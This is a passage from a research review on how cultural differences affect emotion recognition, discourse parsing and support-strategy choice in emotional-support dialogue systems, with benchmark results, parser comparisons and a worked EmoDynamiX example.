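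A check by Chen and colleagues suggests that missing cultural knowledge explains only part of the difference. They gave Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller model, notes on the feelings that Chinese viewers associate with things in the picture, such as a full moon. This raised its accuracy for Chinese from 38.7% to 63.9%. Notes about the wrong culture raised it to 53.6%, more than half of that improvement. Chen and colleagues think that notes of any kind push the model towards the emotions that are common in the test. Much of its original shortfall in Chinese may therefore have come from misjudging which emotions were common, and only the rest from failing to understand Chinese viewers.

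Paintings are very different from the conversations a dialogue system handles. But the same team also tested Qwen3.6-27B on CEDAR's everyday scenes with images, where it scored 44.5% in English, 27.8% in Arabic and 13.8% in Chinese. The gap is therefore not limited to art, and at least one recent model still has it.

### Asking in the user's own language

In 2023, Havaldar and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 follow a culture's norms when addressed in its language, such as Japanese norms in Japanese. They wrote 19 questions that should get different answers in different cultures, such as how one would feel if guests kept their shoes on indoors. They asked these questions either in English, with an added sentence like "You live in Japan," or in the other culture's language, without naming the country.

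Prompts written in Chinese or Japanese produced less appropriate answers than English prompts that mentioned the country. Given an English prompt that mentioned Japan, GPT-4 replied that it would feel nervous about confronting a friend in the friend's home. When the prompt was in Japanese, it called the confrontation "a fun and exciting experience".

Only eight volunteers rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 7, two for each language, so the English answers may have scored highest partly because the English raters were more lenient. The comparison between prompts is more reliable because the same two people in each language rated both kinds of answer. But a single rating covered both what the model said and how natural it sounded, so awkward Japanese could have lowered the score.

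Later studies with many more annotators have often found the same thing. Dai and colleagues tested Gemma3-27B, a Google model, on the Japanese items with images. It was right 44.14% of the time with English instructions and 30.46% with Japanese ones. They suggest that Japanese instructions may bring out stereotypes about Japan. A simpler explanation is that Gemma3 follows English instructions better, but it also scored higher with Arabic instructions (39.30%) than with Japanese ones, and it isn't obvious why it would be stronger in Arabic. Nobody has tested either explanation. Chen and colleagues found a similar drop for Qwen3.6-27B, which predicted Chinese viewers' emotions with 49.6% accuracy when prompted in English and 38.7% when prompted in Chinese. For Arabic viewers, it made no difference whether the prompts were in English or Arabic.

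*CULEMO* (Belay, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides the best data for distinguishing a model's weak language skills from its unfamiliarity with local norms. Its benchmark, CuLEmo, has 400 questions of the form "How would you feel if...?" in six languages, about topics from family life to table manners. At least five native speakers from each of six countries (the United States, the United Arab Emirates, Germany, Ethiopia, India and Mexico) answered every question with joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral. Belay and colleagues translated the questions before anyone labelled them, because emotions don't reliably survive translation. They cite an earlier finding that about half of machine translations from English to Chinese failed to preserve the emotion properly.

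When told that it lived in Ethiopia, GPT-4 matched the Ethiopian answers 54% of the time in English but only 29% in Amharic. The correct answers were the same in both languages, so the drop must come from how GPT-4 handles Amharic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash had almost no such drop. For India, GPT-4 scored 40% in both English and Hindi, and none of the 11 models exceeded 41% in either language, so better Hindi would probably not help much. The models may be unfamiliar with Indian norms, or the Indian answers may be harder to predict. Those answers were unusual compared with the ones from other countries, and matched the German answers on only 29% of questions.

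Naming the country often made little difference to the answer. Belay and colleagues print GPT-4's answers to seven questions, and for six of those questions GPT-4 gave the same answer for all six countries. It predicted that someone who didn't tip a waiter would feel guilty in every country, but most annotators in Germany and the United Arab Emirates were neutral about not tipping.

### When "neutral" is the right answer

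Scores on the German part of CuLEmo depend heavily on one label. German annotators answered "neutral" to 87% of the questions, so a program that always answered "neutral" would score 87%. GPT-4 scored 51% with English prompts, and the best model, Ministral-8B, scored 72% with German prompts. The same program would score 58% for the Emirates, slightly above GPT-4's 55%, and 50.5% for the United States, below GPT-4's 60%.

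A low score for Germany thus mainly means that a model predicted feelings where German annotators reported none. This could be a real cultural difference, and an emotional support system that kept finding distress in calm German messages would annoy its users. But some of the answers are hard to believe. For example, most German annotators said they would feel neutral about being accepted to medical school, while joy was the top answer in all five other countries. It seems more likely that these annotators understood the task differently, or rushed it, than that the answer reflects a cultural difference.

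Other collections have similarly puzzling differences. *Exploring Cultural Nuances in Emotion Perception Across 15 African Languages* (Ahmad, Dudy and colleagues, 2025) compared existing emotion labels on social media posts and news headlines, without testing any models. In isiZulu, 72.3% of the texts were neutral, compared with 24.6% in isiXhosa, a closely related language. The share of negative texts ranged from 9.1% in isiXhosa to 55.3% in Nigerian Pidgin.

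These figures are weak evidence of national temperament because the texts come from different kinds of sources. Headlines tend to be neutral, and earlier research had already found a lot of hostile content on Nigerian social media. The positive figures are also doubtful because Ahmad and colleagues counted surprise as a positive emotion, although in their data it appeared with sadness almost twice as often as with joy. They did not expect the contrast between isiZulu and isiXhosa, because those texts came from the same source.

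These differences still matter for a recogniser because it learns how common each emotion is as well as how people express it. One trained on DailyDialog, which is mostly neutral, will tend to label unclear messages neutral. That would have helped its accuracy on CuLEmo's German answers and hurt it on the isiXhosa texts. A developer who moves a recogniser to a new language should check how often people there report no emotion, and whether "no emotion" means the same to them as it did to the original annotators.

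### Korean conversations

CEDAR and CuLEmo use isolated situations. The Korean dialogues by Lee and colleagues, discussed above, are closer to emotional support because a speaker describes an experience over several turns. To adapt them from EmpatheticDialogues, the researchers had GPT-4o translate the English conversations. Two of the researchers, both native Koreans, then decided which could stay as they were, which needed a Korean setting, and which were too American to keep. They rewrote and relabelled the conversations until they agreed on every one. This produced 1,280 dialogues, 40 for each of 32 emotions, and they wrote another 80 from scratch for *jeong* and *han*.

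Five models recognised the 32 shared emotions less often in Korean than in English:

| Model | English dialogues | Korean dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.2% | 41.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.4% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.5% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 32.7% | 25.7% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 31.4% | 30.3% |

The average drop was about four points, which is small compared with how poorly the models did in English. The researchers acknowledge that it may also have little to do with culture, because the two sets differ in language as well as content. EXAONE, which LG trained on a large amount of Korean text, dropped the least. But a smaller drop did not mean better performance, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped more than EXAONE and was still by far the best on the Korean dialogues.

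*Jeong* and *han* were much harder. When the list of 34 emotions included only the two words, without definitions, the models almost never chose them correctly. Adding a definition from a Korean dictionary worked better than adding its English translation, but recognition still reached only 17.7% for *jeong* and 13.5% for *han*. Random guessing would give about 3%, so the definitions did help. A sentence or two is evidently too little to convey an emotion that Koreans learn from years of examples.

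The models then had to reply to the speaker, and four Korean raters scored the replies from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.64, EXAONE 3.71, Llama 2.94, Qwen2 2.14 and Mistral 2.04. EXAONE outscored Llama and Mistral even though it had recognised slightly fewer emotions in these dialogues. Knowing how Koreans talk to someone who is upset seems to be a partly separate skill from naming the emotion, so a developer can't assume that a model that recognises emotions better will also reply more appropriately. Lee and colleagues attribute EXAONE's advantage to Korean cultural content in its training data. Fluency may also have contributed, since the raters' instructions for this score covered grammar as well as cultural norms.

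### What the speaker felt and what an observer sees

In CEDAR and CuLEmo, the correct answer is the emotion that most annotators imagined feeling in a described situation. The two researchers who adapted the Korean dialogues decided what the fictional speakers felt. In emotional support, the feeling belongs to a real person, and an observer can misread it because the person expresses it in a way that reveals little or because the observer applies the wrong norms to what the person has said.

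Turdubaeva and Lee (2026), in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, tried to separate these. They used a 1990s survey in which students around the world described times they had felt joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame or guilt, so each label comes from the person who had the emotion. From each of 15 countries they took 350 accounts, 50 per emotion, all written in English or translated into it. They call an account's country of origin the "generator".

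The other half of the design is the interpreter, the country whose point of view a model takes when judging an account. For instance, the prompt told the model that it was a person from Zambia and asked for the main emotion it would feel during the event. Six models judged all 5,250 accounts from all 15 points of view, giving 472,500 answers. A grid of each model's results, with a row for each generator and a column for each interpreter, shows whether accuracy varies more by generator or by interpreter.

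GPT-4o's accuracy varied far more with the country an account came from than with the nationality the model answered as. Average accuracy ranged from 62% for accounts from China to 80% for those from Austria and Malawi, but only from 72% to 75% across the nationalities it answered as. Matching the two helped in some cases. GPT-4o judged 67% of the Chinese accounts correctly when it answered as a Chinese person, but it did no better than average on American accounts when it answered as an American.

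Turdubaeva and Lee conclude that the speaker's origin affects accuracy more than the interpreter's does. This is right for these models, but it is weak evidence about human observers. All 15 interpreters were the same model with one word changed in the prompt, and their accuracy may have varied little only because a nationality persona barely alters the model's answers. Human readers from China and Austria might disagree much more.

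The differences between generators also show no clear Western pattern. GPT-4o did better on accounts from Honduras (79%) and India (78%) than on those from the United States (73%) or Sweden (69%). If English training data had simply made it better at recognizing Americans' emotions, one would expect the opposite. Some students may have written more detailed accounts than others, and some translators may have preserved more of the emotion. Because every text was in English, the study can't separate these influences from culture.

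The models had difficulty with some emotions in every country. All six recognised joy well, with F1 scores above 0.93, but their scores for disgust were between 0.37 and 0.65. They often confused guilt with shame and anger with disgust, and labelled several other unpleasant emotions as sadness. A system that mistakes a Chinese user's shame for sadness may therefore make the same mistake with Austrian users.

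The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Suppose the user who wrote "It's fine, he's the manager" was humiliated. If most people from her culture would notice this, labels from native annotators could train a recogniser to detect it. If they would also take her words at face value, better labels won't help, because the feeling isn't in the text. The system would have to ask her or wait for her to say more.

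### Models that misjudge Americans

*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) draws on a study in which 598 European Americans and Latin Americans rated how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. Psychologists call emotions engaging if they connect people with others, as friendly feelings, guilt and shame do, and disengaging if they set a person apart, as pride, anger and frustration do. The Latin Americans said they would express engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, and the European Americans said the reverse.

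Bhattacharyya and colleagues put the same questions to six models, which answered as someone from the United States, Mexico or Chile. They collected 190 answers to every question from each model to compare the spread of answers as well as the averages. All six models reproduced the Latin American pattern, but they also gave the engaging emotions higher ratings when answering as European Americans, the opposite of what the Americans in the study had reported. Most of the models also portrayed Americans as at least as expressive overall as Latin Americans, although Latin Americans were more expressive in the human data.

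So the models were wrong about the group that English training data should represent best. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that developers' efforts to make models friendly and agreeable may be responsible. This is plausible, and it would mean that a model can have a cultural slant that matches no actual culture. When the models chose between pairs of emotions instead of rating each one, only Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to the human pattern for Americans, and only narrowly.

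The models had answered as Mexicans and Chileans in Spanish, the language the participants used in the original study. When the researchers switched to English, all six models came closer to the human results. A shortage of Spanish training text seems an unlikely reason, since Spanish is one of the best-represented languages on the internet.

The models' answers also varied much less than people's. American participants effectively used 4.9 points of the six-point scale, while models answering as Americans used 2.8. Raising the models' temperature, which makes their output more random, did not reliably bring their answers closer to the human results. Even a model that got a country's average right would therefore greatly underestimate how much its people vary, and it would be most wrong about users who differ from their compatriots.

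## How discourse parsers may misread conversation from other cultures

A dialogue system has to recognize the user's emotions, and its discourse parser has to work out the purpose of each message. "He's very busy this month" could answer a question, explain a decision or politely turn down a suggestion. People signal these purposes differently, so a system could misjudge a conversation even if its emotion labels were perfect.

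It is unknown whether culture causes such errors. Nobody appears to have tested a dialogue parser on comparable conversations from two cultures, with members of each culture labelling their own conversations. The closest evidence is on how well parsers work with unfamiliar English and with Japanese and Chinese.

### How a parser links turns

*Structured Dialogue Discourse Parsing* (Chi and Rudnicky, 2022) describes the parser that EmoDynamiX uses. The parser puts a dummy turn ("This is the start of a dialogue") before the first turn, to serve as the parent of any turn that doesn't respond to an earlier one. For every pair of an earlier turn h and a later turn m, an encoder converts the pair's text into a vector, and a second network adjusts the vector based on other pairs involving h or m. The parser then uses the adjusted vector to compute a score θ(h, m, r) for each relation r.

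In training, Chi and Rudnicky raise the probability of the whole tree of links that the annotators drew. But links only run backwards, so any choice of one earlier turn for each turn makes a valid tree. The calculation therefore amounts to a separate choice for every turn:

P(h, r | m) = exp θ(h, m, r) / Σ exp θ(h′, m, r′)

The sum covers every earlier turn h′ and every relation r′. STAC's annotators sometimes linked a turn to two earlier ones. The parser keeps only the link to the more recent turn, which discards about 6% of the corpus's links.

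The exchange about the lost project, slightly changed and with one more turn, shows how this works. The user writes, "My manager gave my project to a colleague" (turn 1). The system asks, "How did you find out?" (turn 2), and she replies, "In the team meeting" (turn 3). The system then says, "I'm sorry he did that" (turn 4). As before, turn 2 is a clarification question about turn 1, and turn 3 answers it (a question-answer pair, in STAC's terms). Turn 4 is a comment that links back to turn 1, because "that" refers to the manager's decision, not the meeting.

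Suppose the parser's scores for turn 4 are 2.1 for a comment on turn 1, 1.4 for a comment on turn 3 and 0.3 for an acknowledgement of turn 3, with negligible scores for all other options. The formula turns these into probabilities of about 60%, 30% and 10%, so the parser returns the right link, but without much confidence.

Wan and colleagues trained this parser on STAC's game chat and measured an F1 of 59.0 for links and relations on STAC's own test set. F1 penalizes both missed and false links, and a link counts as correct here only if both the earlier turn and the relation are right. So roughly four links in ten are wrong even in the kind of conversation the parser was trained on.

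The best result since then is considerably higher. Fan, Li and Zhu (2025) reached 69.0 on STAC and 66.2 on Molweni in *Improving Dialogue Discourse Parsing through Discourse-aware Utterance Clarification*, ahead of the 12 earlier systems in their comparison. They trained one language model to parse dialogue and another to rewrite unclear messages beforehand. In one STAC game, a player writes only "sorry". The parser misread this comment on a theft of resources as an answer refusing a trade, and adding the missing words fixed the error.

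General-purpose models prompted with instructions but not trained on the task have done much worse. In *BeDiscovER* (Li and Carenini, 2025), the best of these models, GPT-5-mini, scored 38.8 on STAC.

### What a change of subject costs within English

Chi and Rudnicky also trained their parser on one of two corpora, STAC and Molweni, and tested it on the other. STAC contains game chat and Molweni contains technical support for Ubuntu, but both are in English and use the same discourse relations.

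| Training corpus | Test corpus | F1, links only | F1, links and relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | STAC | 74.4 | 59.6 |
| STAC | Molweni | 64.5 | 38.0 |
| Molweni | Molweni | 83.5 | 59.9 |
| Molweni | STAC | 50.6 | 31.6 |

The parser lost between a third and a half of its accuracy on an unfamiliar corpus. The parser trained on Molweni did especially poorly. Its link score on STAC was 50.6, lower than the 56.8 that Li, Huber and colleagues (2023) reported in *Discourse Structure Extraction from Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models in Dialogues* for simply linking every message to the previous one.

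Vocabulary explains some of the loss. In *Improving Multi-Party Dialogue Discourse Parsing via Domain Integration*, Liu and Chen (2021) found that STAC and Molweni have few words in common, although most relations are about equally frequent in both. When they trained their own parser on STAC and tested it on Molweni, they raised its score from 26.4 to 33.1 by starting from a pre-trained encoder, training it further on unlabelled text from both corpora and removing rare words that appeared in only one. Labelled examples from both corpora helped far more. A single parser trained on them scored 57.2 on STAC and 56.9 on Molweni, so the same network can handle both subjects if it is trained on both.

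However, the table reflects more than the domain gap, because different people labelled the two corpora. Molweni's student annotators were also not very consistent. Li, Huber and colleagues found groups of nearly identical dialogues in Molweni's test set in which the same messages had different labels. The inconsistencies affected 6% of the links and 14% of the relations. Some of the parser's apparent errors on Molweni may therefore be the annotators' errors.

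*DraDDP* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss on a third corpus, the first season of the American comedy *Friends*. A language model trained on STAC produced a first draft of the labels, and six graduate students in China then labelled the season. Measured against the final labels, the draft scored 72.7 for links and 41.3 for relation types. The same kind of model trained on *Friends* scored 84.7 for links and 53.4 for links and relations together. The draft's most frequent error was labelling a contrast (two speakers have different views) as a correction (one speaker puts the other right).

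Any claim about culture has to take these losses as its baseline. Suppose a parser trained on STAC scored 38 on Korean counselling sessions. That would be a drop of more than 20 points, but it would match the parser's score on English conversations about Ubuntu, so it would not be evidence that Korean habits of conversation caused any of the errors. A researcher would need English counselling sessions with the same kind of labels for comparison. Only the gap between a lower Korean score and the English one could be cultural, and some of that gap might come from the language itself. Wan and colleagues did not measure their parser's accuracy on support conversations in any language.

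### Which relations could go wrong

In a one-to-one conversation, cultural bias would probably cause a parser to mislabel the relations between messages more often than to link the wrong messages. Most messages respond to the one just before. In MODDP, a corpus of two-person scenes from Chinese television dramas, 92% of links join neighbouring messages. It is harder to identify what a reply does, and norms of politeness matter for that task.

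Cross-cultural pragmatics studies how people in different cultures perform acts such as requesting, refusing and apologising. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) summarises its findings on American and Japanese workplaces. In Japan, a direct refusal can seem brusque. Asked whether a report will be ready by 5 p.m., an American who can't finish it might answer "No", while a Japanese colleague might signal hesitation with a phrase that literally means "It is possible". Americans may also take a Japanese "maybe" for agreement and overlook indirect criticism.

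The following cases are invented, and the errors are predictions that nobody has tested.

| What the user does | What the user means | Relation that fits | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies "Maybe" to the suggestion to ask a manager for his reasons | "No" | Contrast | Acknowledgement |
| Sends messages about a father's illness and a long drive to the hospital, then one about resigning | The resignation follows from the rest | Result | Continuation |
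| Ignores a question for ten minutes, then mentions having to cook dinner | "I'd rather not say" | Question-answer pair | Comment |
| Says "hai" ("yes") while a voice assistant is still asking a question | "I'm listening" | Acknowledgement | Question-answer pair |

The first case depends on how the system phrases its suggestion. STAC has no relation for refusing a suggestion, and contrast is probably the nearest. But if the system asks, "Could you talk to him?", then question-answer pair is the correct relation whether "Maybe" means yes or no. The parser would label the reply correctly even though the system missed the refusal. Better parsing can't prevent that error, because STAC's relations don't record whether an answer was positive.

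The order of reasons and main point causes a different difficulty. STAC's scheme labels a reason that follows the main point as an explanation, and a main point that follows its reasons as a result. Textbooks on intercultural communication often attribute the second order to East Asian speakers. Because the parser links each message only to earlier ones, it has to place the reasons before the main point arrives, and it may treat them as separate pieces of news. The planner has the same problem, and might offer sympathy for the father's illness, or advice about it, before the user has mentioned her job.

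The parser receives the text of messages without their timing, so it cannot distinguish an immediate reply from one sent after ten minutes. Some people would take a long pause as reluctance, while others would assume the user had been busy.

Japanese listener signals, called *aizuchi*, include *hai* and *un* (both roughly "yes") and *naruhodo* ("I see"). They often show only that the listener is following. Even when the parser correctly labels one as acknowledgement, a planner could treat it as consent, because the same relation can cover both "I understand" and "I accept". *Aizuchi* occur mainly in speech, so they are a bigger risk for voice assistants than for the typed conversations in ESConv.

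Omitted words could make all these cases harder. Of the ambiguous STAC messages that Fan and colleagues analysed, 60% were unclear because something was missing. Speakers of some languages omit more than English speakers do. *Discourse Centric Evaluation of Machine Translation with a Densely Annotated Parallel Corpus* (2023) points out, for example, that Chinese speakers commonly drop pronouns that English requires. Fan and colleagues fill in the missing words with a rewriting model trained on examples produced by GPT-4, but this remedy might do some harm. If such a model expanded a reluctant "Maybe" into "Maybe I'll try that", the parser would receive the misunderstanding as part of the text.

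These differences may not be large in practice. The findings that Tenzer and colleagues summarise are mostly about speaking to coworkers and supervisors, whose opinion of the speaker matters. A person writing to software has less reason to be tactful and may refuse its suggestions bluntly. Americans also say "maybe" when they mean no. If Japanese users just do so more often, a parser would make the same mistake with both groups, but more often with Japanese users.

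### The closest tests in other languages

*Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs* (Tomisaki, Mikami and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. The researchers used GPT-5.1 to translate STAC into Japanese, along with MSDC, a corpus of chat between pairs of players building structures in *Minecraft*. They kept the links and relations from the English versions, then trained the same kind of parser on each language.

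The parser did about equally well in both languages. Its average F1 across relations was 0.79 in both English and Japanese for MSDC, and 0.60 in English and 0.59 in Japanese for STAC. It scored lower on corrections in STAC in Japanese (0.24, against 0.38 in English), but the test set had only 23 of them. In MSDC, which had 403, it scored slightly higher on corrections in Japanese than in English.

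This is good evidence that the method can handle Japanese vocabulary and grammar. It shows little about culture, because the translation keeps what the original players chose to say. Where an English-speaking player flatly refused a trade, the Japanese version also contains a flat refusal, with no *aizuchi* or evasive "maybe" unless GPT-5.1 added one.

Tomisaki and colleagues also investigated why the scores were so similar. They had expected the particles at the end of Japanese sentences to matter, since these express the speaker's attitude to what they are saying. Most of the particles and connectives they examined made little difference, apart from *demo* ("but"), which helped the parser recognise contrasts. The parser relied mainly on the relations among earlier messages and much less on the content of those messages. The result for particles may not hold for real Japanese conversation,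 because a translation model produced the particles in this corpus, rather than people choosing how to address each other.

The reliance on earlier relations is more worrying. A parser that predicts a conversation will continue in the pattern it learned may do badly when people from another culture organise their conversations differently, even if it handles their words well. The translated corpora can't reveal this problem because their patterns are identical to the English ones.

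Conversations written in Chinese avoid that problem. Liu and colleagues trained one type of parser separately on *Friends* and on MODDP's Chinese dramas, and it scored 53.4 on *Friends* and 53.1 on MODDP for links and relations. STAC's relations thus seem about as learnable from Chinese drama as from American comedy, though the comparison is rough because *Friends* has many group scenes and MODDP has none. However, EmoDynamiX's parser, unlike the one tested on MODDP, was not trained on Chinese examples, and nobody has reported how an English-trained parser would label MODDP's scenes.

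*Zero-shot Chinese Discourse Dependency Parsing via Cross-lingual Mapping* (2019) describes a parser transferred between English and Chinese without labelled Chinese training text, and reports accuracy close to that of leading English parsers. It did not use dialogue, so refusals and listener signals presumably played little part.

Li and Carenini make the widest comparison, covering 16 languages. Their models had to name the relation between two given pieces of text, but didn't have to find the link first. The general-purpose models did about equally badly in most languages and had no clear advantage in English. Thai and Nigerian Pidgin were an exception. Both had roughly 8,000 training examples, but every model did much better on Thai. Li and Carenini think this is because the Thai texts contain many explicit connectives, such as words for "because" and "but", while Nigerian Pidgin has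 fewer and a more flexible word order. Nigerian Pidgin takes most of its vocabulary from English, so similarity to English evidently doesn't guarantee good results. However, connectives are a feature of language rather than culture, and a parser that does poorly without them would also do poorly on terse American messages.

Most of the materials for a better test already exist. DialogueDSA, a corpus of 705 group conversations from Chinese television dramas, follows the same theory of discourse as STAC and DraDDP. A researcher could train a multilingual parser on STAC and compare its errors on the Chinese dramas with its errors on *Friends*. Both are scripted television, so the change of subject from STAC would be about the same. If the parser mistook refusals for acknowledgements far more often in the Chinese scenes, that would be the first real evidence of the problem, although the encoder's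 weak performance in Chinese could still explain part of the difference.

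## How a misread emotion changes the strategy chosen

Errors in emotion recognition and discourse parsing affect users only if they change what the system does next. Readers can trace an error through EmoDynamiX step by step because Wan and colleagues published its formulas. They also measured how well the system performs with some of its parts simplified. The results suggest that the emotion estimate has a modest influence on the choice of strategy on average, but they do not rule out a large influence for some group of users.

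### From emotion scores to a strategy

The recogniser gives each user message a score z for every emotion on its list. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_j = exp(z_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(z_k / τ)

A low temperature τ exaggerates the differences between scores, so most of the probability goes to the top emotion, while a high temperature spreads the probability more evenly. Wan and colleagues started τ at 0.5 and let training adjust it. Its final value therefore depends on what helped predict the ESConv supporters' choices, and it is the same for every user.

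The probabilities then weight the mixture of emotion vectors described earlier, which gives one vector for the user's state at that message. Each of the system's earlier strategies also has a learned vector, which needs no mixing because the strategy is already known.

The next step places the vectors in a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. Five nodes stand for the last five messages and a sixth stands for the reply still to come. The discourse parser's links join the first five, and each of those also has a direct link to the sixth. Every node then takes in information from its neighbours:

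a_ij = LeakyReLU(W_Q g_i + W_K g_j)

α_ij = exp(a_ij) / Σ_m exp(a_im)

new g_i = g_i + LeakyReLU(Σ_m α_im W_V g_m)

Here g_i is the vector of node i, and the sums run over all its neighbours m. LeakyReLU is a function that shrinks negative numbers. The attention weight α_ij sets how much information node i takes from node j. W_Q, W_K and W_V are grids of learned numbers, and each type of link has its own set, so an answer passes on information differently from a correction. A wrong link from the parser can therefore change both which messages influence each other and how. The full system runs several of these calculations in parallel and repeats the step three times.

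Finally, a small network (MLP) chooses the strategy:

o = softmax(MLP(C ‖ g_reply))

C is the RoBERTa encoder's vector for the text of the five messages, g_reply is the vector of the sixth node, and ‖ joins the two end to end. The result, o, contains a probability for each strategy. Any tendency to reflect feelings when the user is sad, for example, comes from the training examples, not from a rule in any of the steps.

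### A worked example with invented numbers

Two users have each lost a project to a colleague. One writes, "I'm so upset that he gave my project away." The other writes, "He gave my project to a colleague. It's fine, he's the manager." Suppose they are equally hurt, and the recogniser scores only neutral, sadness and anger, in that order. It gives the direct complaint (1, 2, 0) and the restrained one (2, 1, 0).

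This example replaces the graph and the final network with two rules to keep the arithmetic short. "Reflect feelings" scores 2 × p(sadness), and "suggest" scores 0.5 + p(neutral). The system picks the strategy with the higher score.

| Message | τ | p(neutral) | p(sadness) | Reflect feelings | Suggest | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 1.73 | 0.62 | Reflect feelings |
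| Restrained | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 1.37 | Suggest |
| Direct | 1 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.74 | Reflect feelings |
| Restrained | 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 1.17 | Suggest |

The first user gets sympathy and the second gets advice. This happens at both temperatures because restraint has changed which emotion scores highest. The lower temperature widens the gap because the ratio of sadness to neutral is exp((z_sadness − z_neutral) / τ). A lead of one point makes sadness 2.7 times as probable as neutral when τ is 1, and 7.4 times when τ is 0.5.

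Among reserved users, a low temperature is worse only for those whose restraint is just enough to put "neutral" in first place. Someone slightly less direct than the first user might score (1.4, 1.6, 0), with sadness still highest. At a temperature close to zero, nearly all the probability would go to sadness, and this user would get the same treatment as the first.

Wan and colleagues tried a range of starting values for τ and got the best results below 1. They suspect this is because DailyDialog's labels are mostly neutral, which makes "neutral" the first or second choice for most messages. When neutral comes second, a low temperature gives the main emotion more weight. When neutral comes first, the second emotion keeps only a small weight, such as a little sadness. For a restrained user, that small weight may be the only sign of distress in the emotion vector, and in the example it drops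 from 0.24 to 0.12 when τ is lowered from 1 to 0.5.

### How much the emotion estimate matters

Wan and colleagues ran ablations, removing or simplifying one part of the system at a time and measuring the result. The scores below are macro F1 for predicting the supporter's strategy. The last score is for a separate baseline that uses only RoBERTa and the text.

| Version | What it does differently | ESConv | AnnoMI |
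|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | | 27.70 | 27.92 |
| Without the parser | Links messages in simple order | 26.64 | 27.04 |
| Without mixed emotions | Keeps only the most probable emotion | 25.90 | 24.71 |
| Without the graph | Inserts emotions and strategies into the text as tags | 25.72 | 26.95 |
| Text only | Has no emotions, links or earlier strategies | 25.04 | 22.26 |

The version in the third row still uses the recogniser but passes on a single label instead of seven probabilities. Its loss of 1.8 points on ESConv therefore measures the benefit of using probabilities instead of a label, not the benefit of knowing the user's emotion. The text-only version is the closest to a system without emotions, and the full system beats it by 2.7 points on ESConv and 5.7 on AnnoMI. Some of that gain must come from the earlier strategies and the links, so the emotion estimate probably adds less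 than 2.7 points on ESConv.

Emotion labels did little to help general-purpose models either. When Wan and colleagues added the recogniser's labels to the prompt, LLaMA3-70B's ESConv score rose from 15.4 to 15.7, while the score for an early version of ChatGPT fell from 18.1 to 16.5.

On this evidence, the influence is modest on average, but it could still be large for a small group. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 test messages come from very reserved users, and that the emotion estimate makes the system choose the wrong strategy for 20 of those messages when it would otherwise have chosen correctly. Overall accuracy would fall by 2 percentage points, but accuracy for the reserved users would fall by 40. Researchers can't check ESConv for this pattern because the published data don't record the users' culture.

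The ablations also measure the effect of losing a useful signal, not the effect of a misleading one. A planner trained without emotion probabilities learns to rely on the text, but one trained with them on ESConv, where they help, will keep using them when they are wrong about other users. Those errors could do much more harm than leaving the probabilities out.

F1 measures how well the planner's choices match those of the human supporters, not how often its choices change. At scores below 30, two versions of the planner could score the same and still choose different strategies for a large share of messages. To find out how much the emotion estimate matters for a particular user, one would have to change the estimate and see whether the strategy changes.

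### When the recogniser reports "neutral"

The disagreements between EmoDynamiX and the human supporters resemble the invented example. ESConv has three strategies that deal mainly with emotion: reflection of feelings, self-disclosure, and affirmation and reassurance. In over 60% of cases where the supporter had used one of these, the system chose a task-oriented strategy instead, often providing suggestions.

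Wan and colleagues then checked which emotion had received the most attention in the graph for the ten most common kinds of disagreement. "Neutral" was generally more common in these cases than in the recogniser's output as a whole, where it accounted for 59%. They concluded that a strategy is easier to predict when the model can detect the emotions the user expresses.

This fits the idea that missing a feeling leads a system to give advice, but it doesn't prove it. Messages without obvious emotion may suit several strategies, so that two human supporters would also disagree about them. A high attention weight doesn't show that the emotion caused the choice. The conversations are also all in English, between people of unknown background, so the pattern may have nothing to do with culture.

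Independent evidence suggests that the recogniser misses a lot. It classified only 0.6% of the ESConv test set as fear, although more than a quarter of the help-seekers in the original release had named anxiety as their main emotion. People don't express their main emotion in every message, so the two figures needn't match, but a gap this large suggests that the recogniser labels much of the anxiety as something else, most likely "neutral".

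### Other ways for cultural norms to reach the strategy

A perfect emotion recogniser would close only one of several routes.

| Route | How a norm could enter | Would better emotion recognition help? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recogniser | It takes restraint for calm | Yes |
| Discourse parser | It takes a polite refusal for an acknowledgement | No |
| Text encoder | It associates certain wordings with certain strategies | No |
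| Strategy labels | ESConv's supporters define the correct choice | No |
| Earlier strategies | A poor choice becomes part of the next decision | Partly |
| Reply-writing model | It words a suitable strategy too bluntly | No |

The text encoder is probably the most important of these for EmoDynamiX, since the text-only version reaches about 90% of the full system's score on ESConv. Its vector goes straight to the final network, bypassing the emotion estimate. This could help or harm. If ESConv contained many users who said "it's fine" about something painful, and supporters who comforted them anyway, the planner could learn to comfort such users even when the recogniser reported "neutral". If the supporters took those users at their word, the planner would learn to do that instead.

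Because earlier strategies influence later ones, a single mistake could affect the rest of the conversation. In Wan and colleagues' tests, the supporter's earlier turns always came from a human, even where EmoDynamiX would have chosen another strategy. In real use, the history would contain the system's own choices. A user who got advice too early might reply with even less emotion, and both the advice and the flat reply would then influence the next choice. It isn't possible to tell from the published scores how often this would happen.

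### The same dependence in language models

Language models that plan and write in one step have no table of emotion vectors, but their replies also vary with something like an estimate of the user's distress. In *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026) split 472 posts by people seeking support in five Reddit communities into pieces. They sent the pieces one at a time to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, which replied to each, giving 3,170 replies in total. A second language model labelled each reply with up to three kinds of support.

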